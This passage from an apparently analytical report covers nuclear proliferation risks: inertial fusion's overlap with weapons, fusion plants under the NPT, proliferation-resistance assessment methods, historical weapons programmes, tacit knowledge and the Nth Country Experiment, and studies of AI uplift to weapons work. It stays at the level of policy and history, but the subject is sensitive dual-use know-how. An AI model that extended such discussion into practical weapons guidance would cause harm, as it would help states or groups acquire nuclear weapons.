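The plants discussed so far hold hot fuel in place with magnets. In inertial confinement fusion, a burst of energy compresses a small capsule of fuel so quickly that it fuses before it can fly apart. In direct drive, lasers hit the capsule itself. In indirect drive, they heat the inside of a tiny metal container, which fills with X-rays that compress the capsule. Modern thermonuclear weapons also use X-rays to compress fusion fuel, but those X-rays come from a fission explosion.

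A National Academies panel examined these targets in 2013. Drawing on its report, Hua and colleagues say that the overlap with weapons lies in targets that ignite, and particularly in indirect drive. In a target that ignites, the fusion reactions keep the fuel hot enough to go on burning. The panel also thought that research laboratories pose a greater proliferation risk than power plants would. This is plausible because a power plant would fire nearly identical capsules repeatedly, while a laboratory can vary them to learn how the physics works.

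The United States classified all its inertial fusion research in the 1960s. It had released almost everything on direct drive by 1974 and nearly all information on laboratory experiments by the mid-1990s. Parts of some computer codes, certain target designs and some historical experiments stayed secret. Hua and colleagues conclude that the concern is fading as computers improve and the open literature grows. But wider access could equally mean that more governments can use the knowledge, and how much secrecy can still protect is a poor measure of the risk.

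In 1995 the Department of Energy judged the proliferation risk of the National Ignition Facility acceptable. It reasoned that the unclassified results would be of little use without data from nuclear tests, and that the government could keep the classified results secret. Goldston and Glaser found both arguments inadequate. They noted that countries developing weapons carry out nuclear tests, so some would have data to combine with the laser results. A country with its own large laser could also produce the kind of results the United States keeps secret.

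On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility achieved ignition. Its lasers delivered about 2 megajoules to an indirect-drive target, and the fusion reactions released about 3 megajoules. The lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment was far from producing net electricity.

Achieving ignition did very little to help more countries acquire nuclear weapons. A building-sized laser cannot replace the fission explosion that sets off a hydrogen bomb, and it does not bring a pure-fusion weapon any closer.

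Laboratory ignition has had a real but limited effect on vertical proliferation. Weapons laboratories can now study burning fusion fuel without a nuclear test and use the results to check their simulations. This helps the United States maintain its warheads under its testing moratorium, and could help other nuclear powers with ignition lasers maintain theirs. The same data could in principle support new designs. But a laboratory capsule is tiny compared with a weapon, so scientists still have to extrapolate, and countries with records of past nuclear tests can do that with much more confidence.

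### Fusion's place under the treaty

Goldston and Glaser argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty could cover fusion plants without amendment. They read Article III, which sets out the duty to accept safeguards, as broad enough to include a plant that could breed fissile material, even if it has no declared fissile material. They thought the IAEA's board or a treaty conference might still need to confirm this reading, and that some inspection rules would have to change.

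Hua and colleagues better describe how governments have understood the treaty. In 1968 the American ambassador to the United Nations said that "controlled thermonuclear fusion technology will not be affected by the treaty", and Germany and Japan recorded similar views. The Additional Protocol defines a reactor as a device that sustains a fission chain reaction. The suppliers' trigger lists explicitly exclude fusion reactors from their entry on reactors.

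Uranium in a fusion plant is still subject to safeguards because the treaty covers it wherever it is, but inspectors have no routine reason to visit a plant that declares no uranium. Hua and colleagues believe the Additional Protocol's provisions for environmental sampling would let inspectors check a suspicious fusion plant, while Ball and colleagues doubt that the protocol's short-notice visits would apply. Sampling in response to suspicion would in any case be a weaker check than regular monitoring, and some countries have not accepted the protocol.

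Safeguards and export controls can be combined. Suppliers of fusion plants could make a detector and blanket sampling a condition of sale, just as suppliers of fission equipment already do with safeguards. This would not require reopening the treaty, and the IAEA's statute already allows it to inspect at a country's request. The arrangement would not cover countries that build their own plants, but it could start with the first exports.

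The best time to settle such conditions is before companies fix their designs. In slides for a meeting of nuclear-materials specialists, Glaser (2025) counted at least 45 companies trying to commercialise fusion. He advised them to involve the IAEA early, choose materials and layouts that make military use difficult, and design plants that inspectors can check.

### Questions about fusion

A superintelligent question-answering AI could help solve some of the hardest problems in magnetic fusion, such as keeping the hot fuel stable, making stronger magnets and finding a reactor wall that survives years of neutron bombardment. The solutions would contribute little to warhead design. Working fusion plants would eventually put powerful neutron sources in more countries, but governments could set conditions on the plants, as they can with new fission reactors.

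Questions about blanket design need more care. An answerer asked for the best blanket could include slow plutonium breeding and easy inspection among the requirements, along with heat and tritium production. Explaining how to add heavy elements to a blanket and recover them while the plant runs would be riskier. Someone might ask because they want to burn nuclear waste, one proposed use of machines that combine fusion and fission, but a government could use the same method to breed plutonium.

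In inertial fusion, the dangerous questions are more central to the research. More efficient lasers and cheaper capsule manufacturing would help a power company without explaining how burning fuel behaves. A method for getting far more energy from an indirect-drive target could add to what a weapons laboratory knows, and laboratories already use AI to help design targets. Direct drive partly avoids this problem because most of its physics has been public since the 1970s. An answer about power stations could recommend it, though a good enough account of ignition in any target would still interest weapons designers.

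## How proliferation resistance is assessed

Sealed cores, pebble beds and fusion blankets each make some routes to weapons material harder and others easier. Since the 1970s analysts have looked for a systematic way to compare the proliferation resistance of such systems. The IAEA defines proliferation resistance as the characteristics of a nuclear energy system that hinder a state seeking nuclear explosives from diverting nuclear material, producing it without declaring it, or misusing technology. Protection against theft and sabotage is a separate subject, called physical protection, but analysts often study the two together.

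Intrinsic resistance comes from physics and engineering, such as the radiation around spent fuel or the bulk of a fuel assembly. Extrinsic resistance comes from institutional measures such as inspections, treaty commitments and the conditions suppliers attach to a sale. The two depend on each other. A core that stays sealed for decades is an intrinsic feature, but it provides much less resistance if the government will not let inspectors check the seal.

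Specialists avoid the term "proliferation-proof". Two large studies around 1980, one by the IAEA and one by the US Department of Energy, concluded that no technical arrangement would stop a state determined to have a weapon. The National Research Council reached the same conclusion in *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013), a review for two of the department's offices. The reviewers also heard that officials were wary of formal assessments partly because people might take "resistant" to mean "proof".

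### The Generation IV method

The best-developed method comes from the Generation IV International Forum, a group of governments that jointly research six types of advanced reactor. Its *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011) has three stages, called challenges, system response and outcomes.

Analysts first define the threat by describing a state's technical skills, industry, uranium supplies and the kind of arsenal it wants. Then they choose its strategy, which might be to secretly divert declared material, secretly misuse a declared plant, do either openly, or build a hidden plant, possibly by copying declared equipment. Studies of fusion plants use similar scenarios. Analysts assume that the state has already decided to seek nuclear weapons and do not estimate how likely that is.

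In the second stage, analysts divide the energy system into parts, such as a reactor or a fuel store, and list what a state could divert, misuse or copy in each. For each target, they trace the pathways a state could follow to acquire material, process it and make a weapon. They rate each pathway on six measures. Four measure how technically difficult the pathway is for the state, how much it costs, how long it takes and what type of material it yields. The other two measure how likely inspectors are to detect the attempt and how efficiently they use their staff and money.

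Analysts can build up the detection probability from the separate steps of a pathway. If the chance of detecting step *i* is pᵢ, and the steps are independent, the chance of detecting at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If inspectors have an independent 30 percent chance of detecting each of three steps, they have about a 66 percent chance of detecting at least one. Real steps are seldom independent, though, because inspectors who cannot enter a site will miss everything that happens there.

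The efficiency measure, which can be expressed as the electricity a plant generates per day of inspection, has a flaw that the forum points out. A pebble-bed reactor scores badly because it has so many pebbles to count, but having to collect a great many pebbles may be what makes diversion hard.

In the last stage, analysts compare pathways to find the weakest. The forum does not combine the six measures into one score, because any weighting would assume that analysts know what a proliferating state cares about. Analysts compare pathways measure by measure. If one pathway is harder for the state than another on every measure, they can rank the two without weights. They leave the rest unranked and treat them as different kinds of weakness. They also report results separately for each threat, with ratings from "very low" to "very high" and a range where the experts are unsure.

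### INPRO and material attractiveness

The IAEA's method is part of its International Project on Innovative Nuclear Reactors and Fuel Cycles (INPRO), which also assesses economics, waste, safety and other matters. INPRO derives requirements from basic principles, and each requirement has criteria that pair an indicator with an acceptance limit. An assessor checks whether the system meets these limits, whereas analysts using the Generation IV International Forum's method look for the weakest pathway.

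That approach needs agreed limits. In its 2008 guidance, the IAEA acknowledged that its consultants had not agreed on scales for some indicators or on some of the limits. Several experts from the Generation IV International Forum helped write a later update, which streamlined the assessment and strengthened the requirements on how attractive a system is for weapons use. The forum has also updated its 2011 papers on the six reactor types. Its own assessment method appears to remain at the sixth revision, from 2011, with no new edition in 2025 or 2026.

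Both methods need a way to rate materials. A figure of merit for material attractiveness combines several properties into one number for how useful a material would be in a weapon. The usual properties are how much of the material a weapon would need, how much heat it gives off, how dangerous it is to handle and how many neutrons it emits spontaneously. The forum prefers broad ranked categories, and in 2011 it said the right boundaries between them were still under discussion.

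Ratings also differ in the form of the material they assess. The forum's measure applies to the metal a state would have after processing, while the Department of Energy's attractiveness levels apply to material as it exists in a plant. Spent fuel can therefore look safe on the department's scale, which suits the problem of theft, but much less safe on the forum's. The department's scale, as the forum reproduces it, also puts all uranium below 20 percent enrichment in its lowest level, so a score based on it would not reflect the HALEU dispute.

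### Two invented reactors

Some methods produce a single number. One from Texas A&M University combines 14 weighted attributes into a value between 0 and 1. The following example uses invented reactors, scores and weights to show how much the result can depend on the weights. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more resistance.

| Attribute | Reactor A | Reactor B | Weights 1 | Weights 2 |
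|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattractive material | 8 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Technical difficulty | 7 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Time needed | 5 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chance of detection | 3 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **Total, weights 1** | **6.6** | **5.2** | | |
| **Total, weights 2** | **4.9** | **6.8** | | |

The same attribute scores put Reactor A ahead under the first set of weights and Reactor B ahead under the second. The first set might suit a buyer with little nuclear industry, for which poor material and hard engineering are real obstacles. The second might suit a technically strong country, where early warning matters more. Equal weights give 5.75 for A and 6.0 for B, but a one-point error in a single score could erase that difference. B overtakes A once detection carries more than about 22 percent of the weight, if the other three attributes share the rest equally.

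The forum's approach would leave the two reactors unranked, because each is better on two attributes. This is less convenient for a minister who has to choose between them, but it reflects the scores more fairly.

### The 2013 review and its answers

The National Research Council panel examined six methods, including those of the forum and Texas A&M. It thought the basic approach was sound, because dividing a fuel cycle into steps and rating the barriers at each one helps analysts organise a complicated subject. Its main objection was that the methods measure resistance, while governments usually need to know about risk. Some analysts define risk by the probability that a state will try a pathway, the probability that it will succeed and the consequences if it does. Resistance affects only the two probabilities. None of the six methods captured the circumstances of a particular country.

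The panel also found the methods poorly executed. All of them rely on expert judgement, but none documented how it had chosen its experts, and some gathered opinions by questionnaire, so the experts never had to defend their ratings to one another. Few of the studies tested how much their results would change under different assumptions. Even figures that look purely technical can depend on judgement. For example, spent fuel officially counts as self-protecting against theft above a certain radiation level, but some specialists would set that level five times higher.

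When the panel asked for cases in which a formal assessment method had influenced American policy, it received two. In one, a study of future fuel cycles found complementary risks and benefits and named no preferred option, while a parallel environmental report named recycling as the department's preference. The other concerned pyroprocessing. The United States had at first told South Korea that pyroprocessing did not count as reprocessing. A later assessment using the forum's method found a negligible difference between pyroprocessing and conventional reprocessing when both were compared with disposing of spent fuel whole. The US government used the finding in part to justify a change of policy, which South Korea contested. The pyroprocessing case is the better evidence that a formal assessment can influence policy, and it also shows that conclusions about an immature technology can become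 outdated.

Officials told the panel that they did not want to depend on a single combined number or feel bound by it, and usually preferred a team of specialists assembled for each question. The panel recommended against a new research programme on the methods. For choices about future fuel cycles, it suggested a short set of questions comparing each proposal with disposing of spent fuel without reprocessing it. Analysts would revisit these questions as the design matured.

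Defenders can answer some of these criticisms. The forum's method avoids a single score, and the panel acknowledged that many such methods do not need one. The 2011 revision also conceded that informal questioning of experts often gives biased results, and it added guidance on formal questioning, though the panel thought this insufficient because it still relied on a survey form. *Status of the Generation IV Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Evaluation Methodology*, from the European Commission's research centre, calls the method "mature, generic and comprehensive". In *The GIF Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Methodology*, members of the working group describe testing it on a complete but hypothetical sodium-cooled reactor system and learning a good deal. Such a test can show that analysts are able to carry out the method, but not that the ratings match what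 states would do.

Assessment is easier to defend in the more modest role of helping designers. In a position paper, Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory (NNL, 2019) wants designers to demonstrate resistance through choices such as not separating high-quality fissile material, and assessment to make decisions more transparent and consistent. The panel's criticisms do little to undermine this use, because a designer who learns that one pipe or store is the weakest point can change it, whether or not the overall rating means much.

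### Civilian programmes and the historical record

No one can test these ratings directly against history, because few states have tried to build weapons and most kept the details secret. Political scientists have tested the broader question of whether civilian nuclear activity makes weapons more likely.

Fuhrmann studied peaceful nuclear assistance between countries in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) and a companion study, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), which used a data set of more than 2,000 bilateral cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that states receiving assistance were more likely both to pursue and to acquire nuclear weapons, even when the help was of a kind governments consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research and power reactors. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

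Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, compared countries with and without nuclear energy programmes and found no significant difference in how likely they were to seek or acquire weapons. *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017), a summary of the research, gives the period as 1954 to 2000. More than 15 countries have pursued weapons since the first power reactor started up, and only five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) began doing so after they had an energy programme. Miller accepts that such programmes increase technical capacity, but argues that they also attract monitoring that can expose a weapons effort, and that they give a country more to lose from sanctions.

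Miller's result is less reassuring than his title. CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons*, a critical article, points out that by Miller's own figures the annual probability of starting a weapons programme is more than twice as high in countries with an energy programme, defined as a power reactor operating or under construction. The title and this comparison can both be true. By the standard Poisson calculation, a count of five cases is compatible with an expected number from about 1.6 to 11.7, so the data can neither establish a doubling of the risk nor rule one out.

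Fuhrmann's study has a different weakness. His companion paper found that nonproliferation concerns explained very little about which countries received help. Suppliers used assistance to strengthen allies and limit rivals' influence, according to a Rising Powers Initiative account of his later book. A country in a tense region might therefore be more likely both to receive help and to want a bomb. Statistical controls can correct for this only to the extent that the study measured the factors involved.

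The two studies also count different things. Iraq received French, Italian and Brazilian nuclear exports between 1975 and 1981 but never had a power station, so it counts as a recipient in Fuhrmann's study but not as an energy programme in Miller's. It is quite possible that training and research equipment help a weapons programme, while power reactors, which bring inspectors and foreign fuel suppliers, mostly make one riskier to run. The restraint Miller attributes to power reactors may not last. His Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, warns that a shrinking American nuclear industry gives the United States less leverage over other countries' programmes.

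Miller's argument implies that much of the protection against proliferation came from outside the reactor, which is awkward for the assessment methods. Two identical plants in different countries could carry very different risks if only one depended on imported fuel.

### A score as a release rule

A superintelligent answerer could score every reactor design it produced and release only those above a pass mark. Somebody would have to set the weights for the scoring criteria, and in the invented example that choice alone decided which reactor ranked first. A pass mark also needs a score that is meaningful on its own, but these methods were built to compare designs. The answerer might be a better judge than a panel of experts, but it would be scoring its own designs, and there are too few historical cases to check its scores.

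An answer, such as a drawing, would come without extrinsic measures like inspections. The National Research Council panel noted that analysts could assess an open breakout by counting intrinsic features alone. That stricter test would suit whoever gives the answer better than a score that assumes cooperative governments and working cameras.

A civilian nuclear system might contribute most to a weapons programme by helping a state build a hidden plant, which the methods can hardly score. The forum tells analysts to look for information or equipment in the system that could help a state do this, if the state could not otherwise get it. This is close to asking about marginal contribution. But the forum warns that estimates of detection for such plants may be very uncertain, and suggests that analysts may have to describe the means of detection in words. In 2011 the IAEA had no numerical detection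 goals for clandestine facilities. A reactor could therefore earn high ratings on every declared pathway even if its design documents explained a compact way to separate plutonium.

Analysts normally assess one energy system against one type of state, which does not capture how knowledge spreads. Technical knowledge can be copied to any number of states, and the state of concern may never build the reactor. Kemp's history of centrifuges suggests that many governments could already attempt a hidden enrichment plant, so a proliferation-resistant reactor would block a route to weapons they did not need to take.

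Comparing designs measure by measure would be a safer rule than setting a pass mark. If a proposed design were worse than an existing reactor on every measure, it would score worse under any weighting, and the answerer could withhold it without deciding which measures matter most. Passing that test should not be enough for release, because the answerer would still have to consider what a reader could do with the explanation if nobody ever built the plant.

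## Tacit knowledge and whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

Someone can have a correct explanation of a process and still fail to carry it out. The Edinburgh researchers Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this point to disarmament in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), arguing that if the world stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, it would partly lose the ability to make them.

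Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so a document or computer file can convey it to a stranger. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody could. Most people who ride a bicycle could not say how they do it, and children don't learn to ride from a list of instructions.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain, who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Polanyi had a political motive. He opposed state planning of science, and if only working scientists had this knowledge, the state had good reason to leave them alone. The idea is useful whatever one thinks of his politics. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron,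 an early particle accelerator, but other laboratories in the 1930s often could not build one without hiring someone who had worked with Lawrence.

### The argument and its evidence

The uninvention thesis depends on two claims, that designing and making nuclear weapons takes judgement people learn only by practice, and that this judgement is lost if those who have it die without training successors. If both are true, a new team starting after a long halt would have the textbooks and perhaps the old drawings, but would have to repeat much of the original work. MacKenzie and Spinardi were answering people who dismiss disarmament because "you can't uninvent the bomb". They did not expect nuclear physics to be forgotten or the bomb to become impossible.

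In *Knowing Machines* (1996), MacKenzie reprinted the article with light edits. The article's first body of evidence is the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The basic idea of the bomb was already in place when work began there in 1943, and the physicists expected the design to be easy. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the bomb would be obvious once there was enough plutonium. The first plan, in late 1942, had room for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much of it came from engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

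MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still relied on experience to judge which parts to trust. One had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design and could not, because the knowledge was "too dynamic". They thought a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to finish training. Their estimates of the number of fully experienced designers in the country in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy. Manufacturing also took judgement, because parts picked up nicks and scratches during assembly and designers at Livermore had to decide which of them mattered. They handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system.

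The third body of evidence is the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. If drawings were enough to build a bomb, later programmes should have been much quicker than the first.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Close contact with an earlier design team | Began by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
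| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow. When Yuli Khariton, who led the team, asked for 70 people to start a design centre, officials wondered why he needed so many. He ended up with many times that number, and later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. The British had Fuchs himself and more than twenty other people who had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory, hoping to skip the laborious part, but still took five years, and their bomb differed from the American one. According to American officials, Pakistan later needed several years to master a complete, tested design that China had given it.

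### How far this evidence goes

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged weaknesses in their case. Every foreign programme had to produce its own fissile material as well as a design, so the dates are not a measure of how long the design alone took. The Soviet Union spent its four years building an entire industry in a country that the war had wrecked. They therefore declined to say how long designing a weapon takes.

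The designers' testimony may be biased, because the laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests in the early 1990s and the claim that experience was indispensable supported the case for more tests. But the minority at the laboratories who favoured a ban agreed that tacit knowledge mattered, as did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to argue that their programs were enough. A more serious limit is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on highly refined warheads with little margin for error. Larger and simpler weapons tolerate more error, so experience may matter less in designing them.

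Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures, even though its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. The failures are weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than they first appear, because Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying. The first tests of the other countries all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi concede counts against a strong version of their thesis.

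They also accept that the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge moves, because engineers build skills into machines that other people can buy. Dennis gives the example of the standard method for copying DNA, which at first depended on one technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory and is now done by a machine that laboratories buy. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought advanced equipment and relevant software for its weapons work from Western companies, and it had plenty of trained staff. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote that Iraq still needed time to learn to use the equipment and had not solved all its problems by the time it lost the war. In the same article, they accepted that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

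All this supports the claim that documents save a new programme less time than one would expect, but it gives much less support to the claim that a country with the knowledge would lose it.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Three decades before the uninvention article, an American government experiment produced evidence against its argument. In early 1964 four countries had nuclear weapons and China was close to a test. Pentagon officials wanted to know which other countries could build them, so Livermore set up the Nth Country Experiment.

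According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the laboratory chose three physicists with recent doctorates because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. Their task was to produce a credible design using only unclassified sources. They could also request tests by sending written descriptions through an intermediary to weapons designers whose identities they did not know. The designers calculated what would have happened in each test and sent back the result.

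The three began in a university library. Much of what they needed came from Atoms for Peace, the American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. They worked part-time for three years and submitted a design in 1967, but nobody told them how they had done. The Pentagon then sent them to lecture at government agencies and laboratories. After the last briefing, a Livermore designer told them that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. Their four-page list of sources is still classified.

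Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was access to fissile material, not scientific know-how. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the physicists never had to handle plutonium, train machinists or make two parts match, and those are the stages where tacit knowledge should matter most. They did roughly the work that Los Alamos had done by 1943, before it needed thousands of people.

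The way the team got its test results may also have made the work easier. In a real experiment the apparatus can fail, and the team has to work out whether the fault lies in the theory or the equipment. Here, some of the world's most experienced designers calculated the results and sent them back. The final verdict was also an expert opinion, since nobody built the device. That opinion deserves some weight, particularly for a basic weapon, but MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees said that even their best calculations often differed from the measured result.

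Still, the experiment weakens the first premise for simple designs. Newcomers with no weapons training worked one out from the open literature in their spare time. They also "knew it could work", as one of them said, which the Manhattan Project's scientists had not, and no halt could take that knowledge away.

### Fogbank

The second premise needs an example of people losing knowledge they once had. The best documented case involves a classified material codenamed Fogbank, used in the W76 warhead on the US Navy's Trident missiles. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s and later closed the plant. When NNSA needed more to refurbish the warheads, the agency could not make any.

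GAO reported in 2009 that the first refurbished warhead had slipped from September 2007 to September 2008, and that NNSA had spent $69 million on the production problems. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* quotes the auditors' explanation that NNSA had kept few records of the production process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

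People disagreed about what this meant. In the Los Angeles Times article *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, an NNSA spokesman said the department had not lost its crucial skills, although keeping experienced scientists was "an ongoing concern". The same article reported that engineers at Oak Ridge had tried and failed to duplicate the component over several years. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the auditors had found bad management, because NNSA had identified the risk but failed to carry out its own plan for dealing with it. Bad management and lost knowledge are compatible explanations, since the lost knowledge was the reason managers needed to start earlier.

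The loss of Fogbank was only partly a loss of tacit knowledge, because the missing records were explicit knowledge that somebody could have written down. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA said it had solved the problems with help from its other sites and from commercial companies, and that the new material was at least as good as the old. A halt of perhaps two decades was enough to lose one process, but a rich country with its weapons laboratories intact recovered it within a few years. A country that had closed its laboratories and dispersed the staff would presumably find this harder. But the companies' help suggests that some of the relevant skill had survived outside the weapons complex, where disarmament would not remove it.

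### Slowing a programme and unmaking one

Dennis tells intelligence analysts that a lack of tacit knowledge is not a "show stopper" but a "show slower". A programme without this knowledge fails more often early on, costs more and takes longer, and the delay gives other governments time to act. It is also harder for outsiders to assess. Dennis thinks Western agencies misjudged Iraq because they expected it to start with the technology other countries had reached, when it had gone back to an American enrichment method from the 1940s. He doubts that Libya could have used the complete weapons-production system that A. Q. Khan's network promised it, because it is unclear who there had the skills to run it.

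Some governments get these skills through civilian work. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, points out that there was no exodus of weapons scientists to states seeking the bomb after the Soviet Union collapsed, although Western officials had feared one and paid for programmes to keep the scientists employed at home. Successful weapons programmes nearly always relied on their own countries' citizens, many of whom had trained abroad in civilian nuclear laboratories. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne in the United States, and one later led his country's Atomic Energy Board. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites. The role of civilian training helps to explain Fuhrmann's finding that even harmless-looking assistance, such as training, made weapons programmes more likely.

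Dual-use overlap makes nuclear weapons harder to uninvent. If weapons work stopped, no new warhead designers would be trained and the knowledge specific to weapons would fade, but universities and industry would go on training metallurgists, machinists and nuclear engineers.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, has a more modest aim than uninvention. He accepts that a disarmed state determined to rearm, whatever the time and cost, would probably succeed. He therefore treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, ranging from dismantling warheads while keeping the components and factories to giving up every means of making warheads. He describes a weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs that deteriorates unless people continue to fund it, recruit for it and justify it. Letting tacit knowledge erode is one part of dismantling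 that network.

Ritchie notes that a country with power reactors or nuclear submarines could rearm more easily than one without. The far end of his scale would therefore include limits on civilian reactors and fuel plants, which would conflict with the right to peaceful nuclear energy in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He calls his analysis speculative because no established nuclear power has ever disarmed, South Africa being the closest case.

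### Whether an AI could convey or replace it

All these arguments assume that know-how passes between people, or that each new team has to rediscover it. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, think AI may change that. They expect language models trained on scientific papers and technical manuals to be able to guide less experienced staff through weapons work, and in the worst case to rival whole design teams within a few years. Although companies have no reason to build a bomb-making model, they have good reason to build models that are skilled in mathematics, programming and engineering, and the same abilities would help a weapons programme. The paper uses these claims in a model of a race between proliferators and detectors, but the model assumes that AI's contribution will grow, so it is not evidence of that growth.

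They also report a doubt from Montgomery (2025), who suggests that states may struggle to absorb AI into their nuclear programmes, as weak institutions did with earlier technologies. They reply that AI is a commercial product, so most states will already have people who use it well, and they compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military's drone operators. The comparison is not close, because drone racers already knew how to fly drones, which was the skill the army needed, whereas being good at using a chatbot does not teach someone to work uranium. Montgomery's point also fits Kemp's history of centrifuges, in which the remaining obstacle for most countries was running an organised research programme.

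Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, reach a similarly cautious view. Their year-long study, funded by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, collected the judgements of weapons specialists through a survey, interviews and a workshop. They expect that over the next five to ten years AI will make work on nuclear weapons more efficient but not more accessible. One reason is that AI learns from data, so it cannot help directly with tacit knowledge, which by definition nobody has turned into data. They allow that AI could help indirectly through machines it controls, such as 3D printers. They acknowledge that their findings are expert opinion about the future, with hardly any cases to draw on.

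The nearest thing to a direct test comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of hands-on laboratory tasks using either internet search alone or internet search and AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, against five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, including cell culture, where 69 percent succeeded against 55 percent, although chance could explain a gap of that size. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered it, to 2.6.

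The result suggests that written advice, even when it is patient and tailored to the question, did not by itself give beginners the hands-on skill to finish a long procedure. That lesson applies to nuclear work, but the result is otherwise a poor guide. Biology has standard kits and a huge open literature, while much of the practical literature on weapons is secret, so AI might help less with weapons. However, a government would employ trained engineers for years instead of novices for a few weeks, and they could make better use of good advice. The models were also from mid-2025, and later ones may do better.

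A superintelligent answerer would differ from those models mainly in what it could work out for itself. Some tacit knowledge is unwritten only because nobody thought it worth writing down. Carrigan describes Iranian engineers who lost a significant number of centrifuges before tracing the failures to a small habit of the technicians who assembled them. Their documents lacked only a sentence about this habit. An answerer given a description of the failures might have supplied that sentence on the first day. The advice would have sounded trivial, but its marginal contribution would have been large.

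Other parts of tacit knowledge would be harder to replace. Machinists would still need practice, though a good coach could shorten it, and officials would still have to keep a large organisation running smoothly. The answerer could not report facts that otherwise come only from experiments unless it could calculate them, and whether simulation can replace tests in this way is an open question. It would therefore help most in a state that already had competent engineers and was stuck on a practical problem, and least in a small group with no laboratory.

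The second premise of MacKenzie and Spinardi's uninvention thesis relies on the fact that designers retire and die. It would also be weaker if a system could reconstruct most of what they knew, or had learned it from their records before they left, because a halt in weapons work would then erode much less of that knowledge.

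## Nuclear simulation codes and AI models trained on them

An AI that could calculate the result of an experiment would let a weapons programme's engineers learn with less testing. Engineers already use simulation codes, programs that apply the laws of physics to predict how a reactor, a radiation shield or a fusion capsule will behave. These codes can be slow, so researchers have begun training AI models to imitate them.

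### What the codes compute

Reactor and shielding engineers often need to know where neutrons go, which they can calculate with a neutron transport code. The code starts from a description of an object, including its shape, materials and temperature. Many of these codes use the Monte Carlo method, which simulates neutrons one at a time. The program draws random numbers to decide how far each neutron travels before it hits a nucleus, and whether it then bounces off, gets absorbed or causes fission. These probabilities come largely from laboratory measurements. After simulating a great many neutrons, the program counts how many ended up in the region the engineer is studying.

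If a program simulates N neutrons and a fraction p of them gets through a wall, the relative error in its estimate of p is about 1/√(pN). For a wall that lets through one neutron in 10,000, a 1 percent error requires simulating about 100 million neutrons. Some techniques reduce this number, but a detailed model of a whole reactor can still take a long time to run on a large computer.

Radiation-hydrodynamics codes simulate matter so hot that it flows like a fluid while X-rays and other radiation carry energy through it. MULTI-IFE, an open-source code for fusion research, divides a fuel capsule into thin layers and calculates how each layer moves and heats up in very short time steps.

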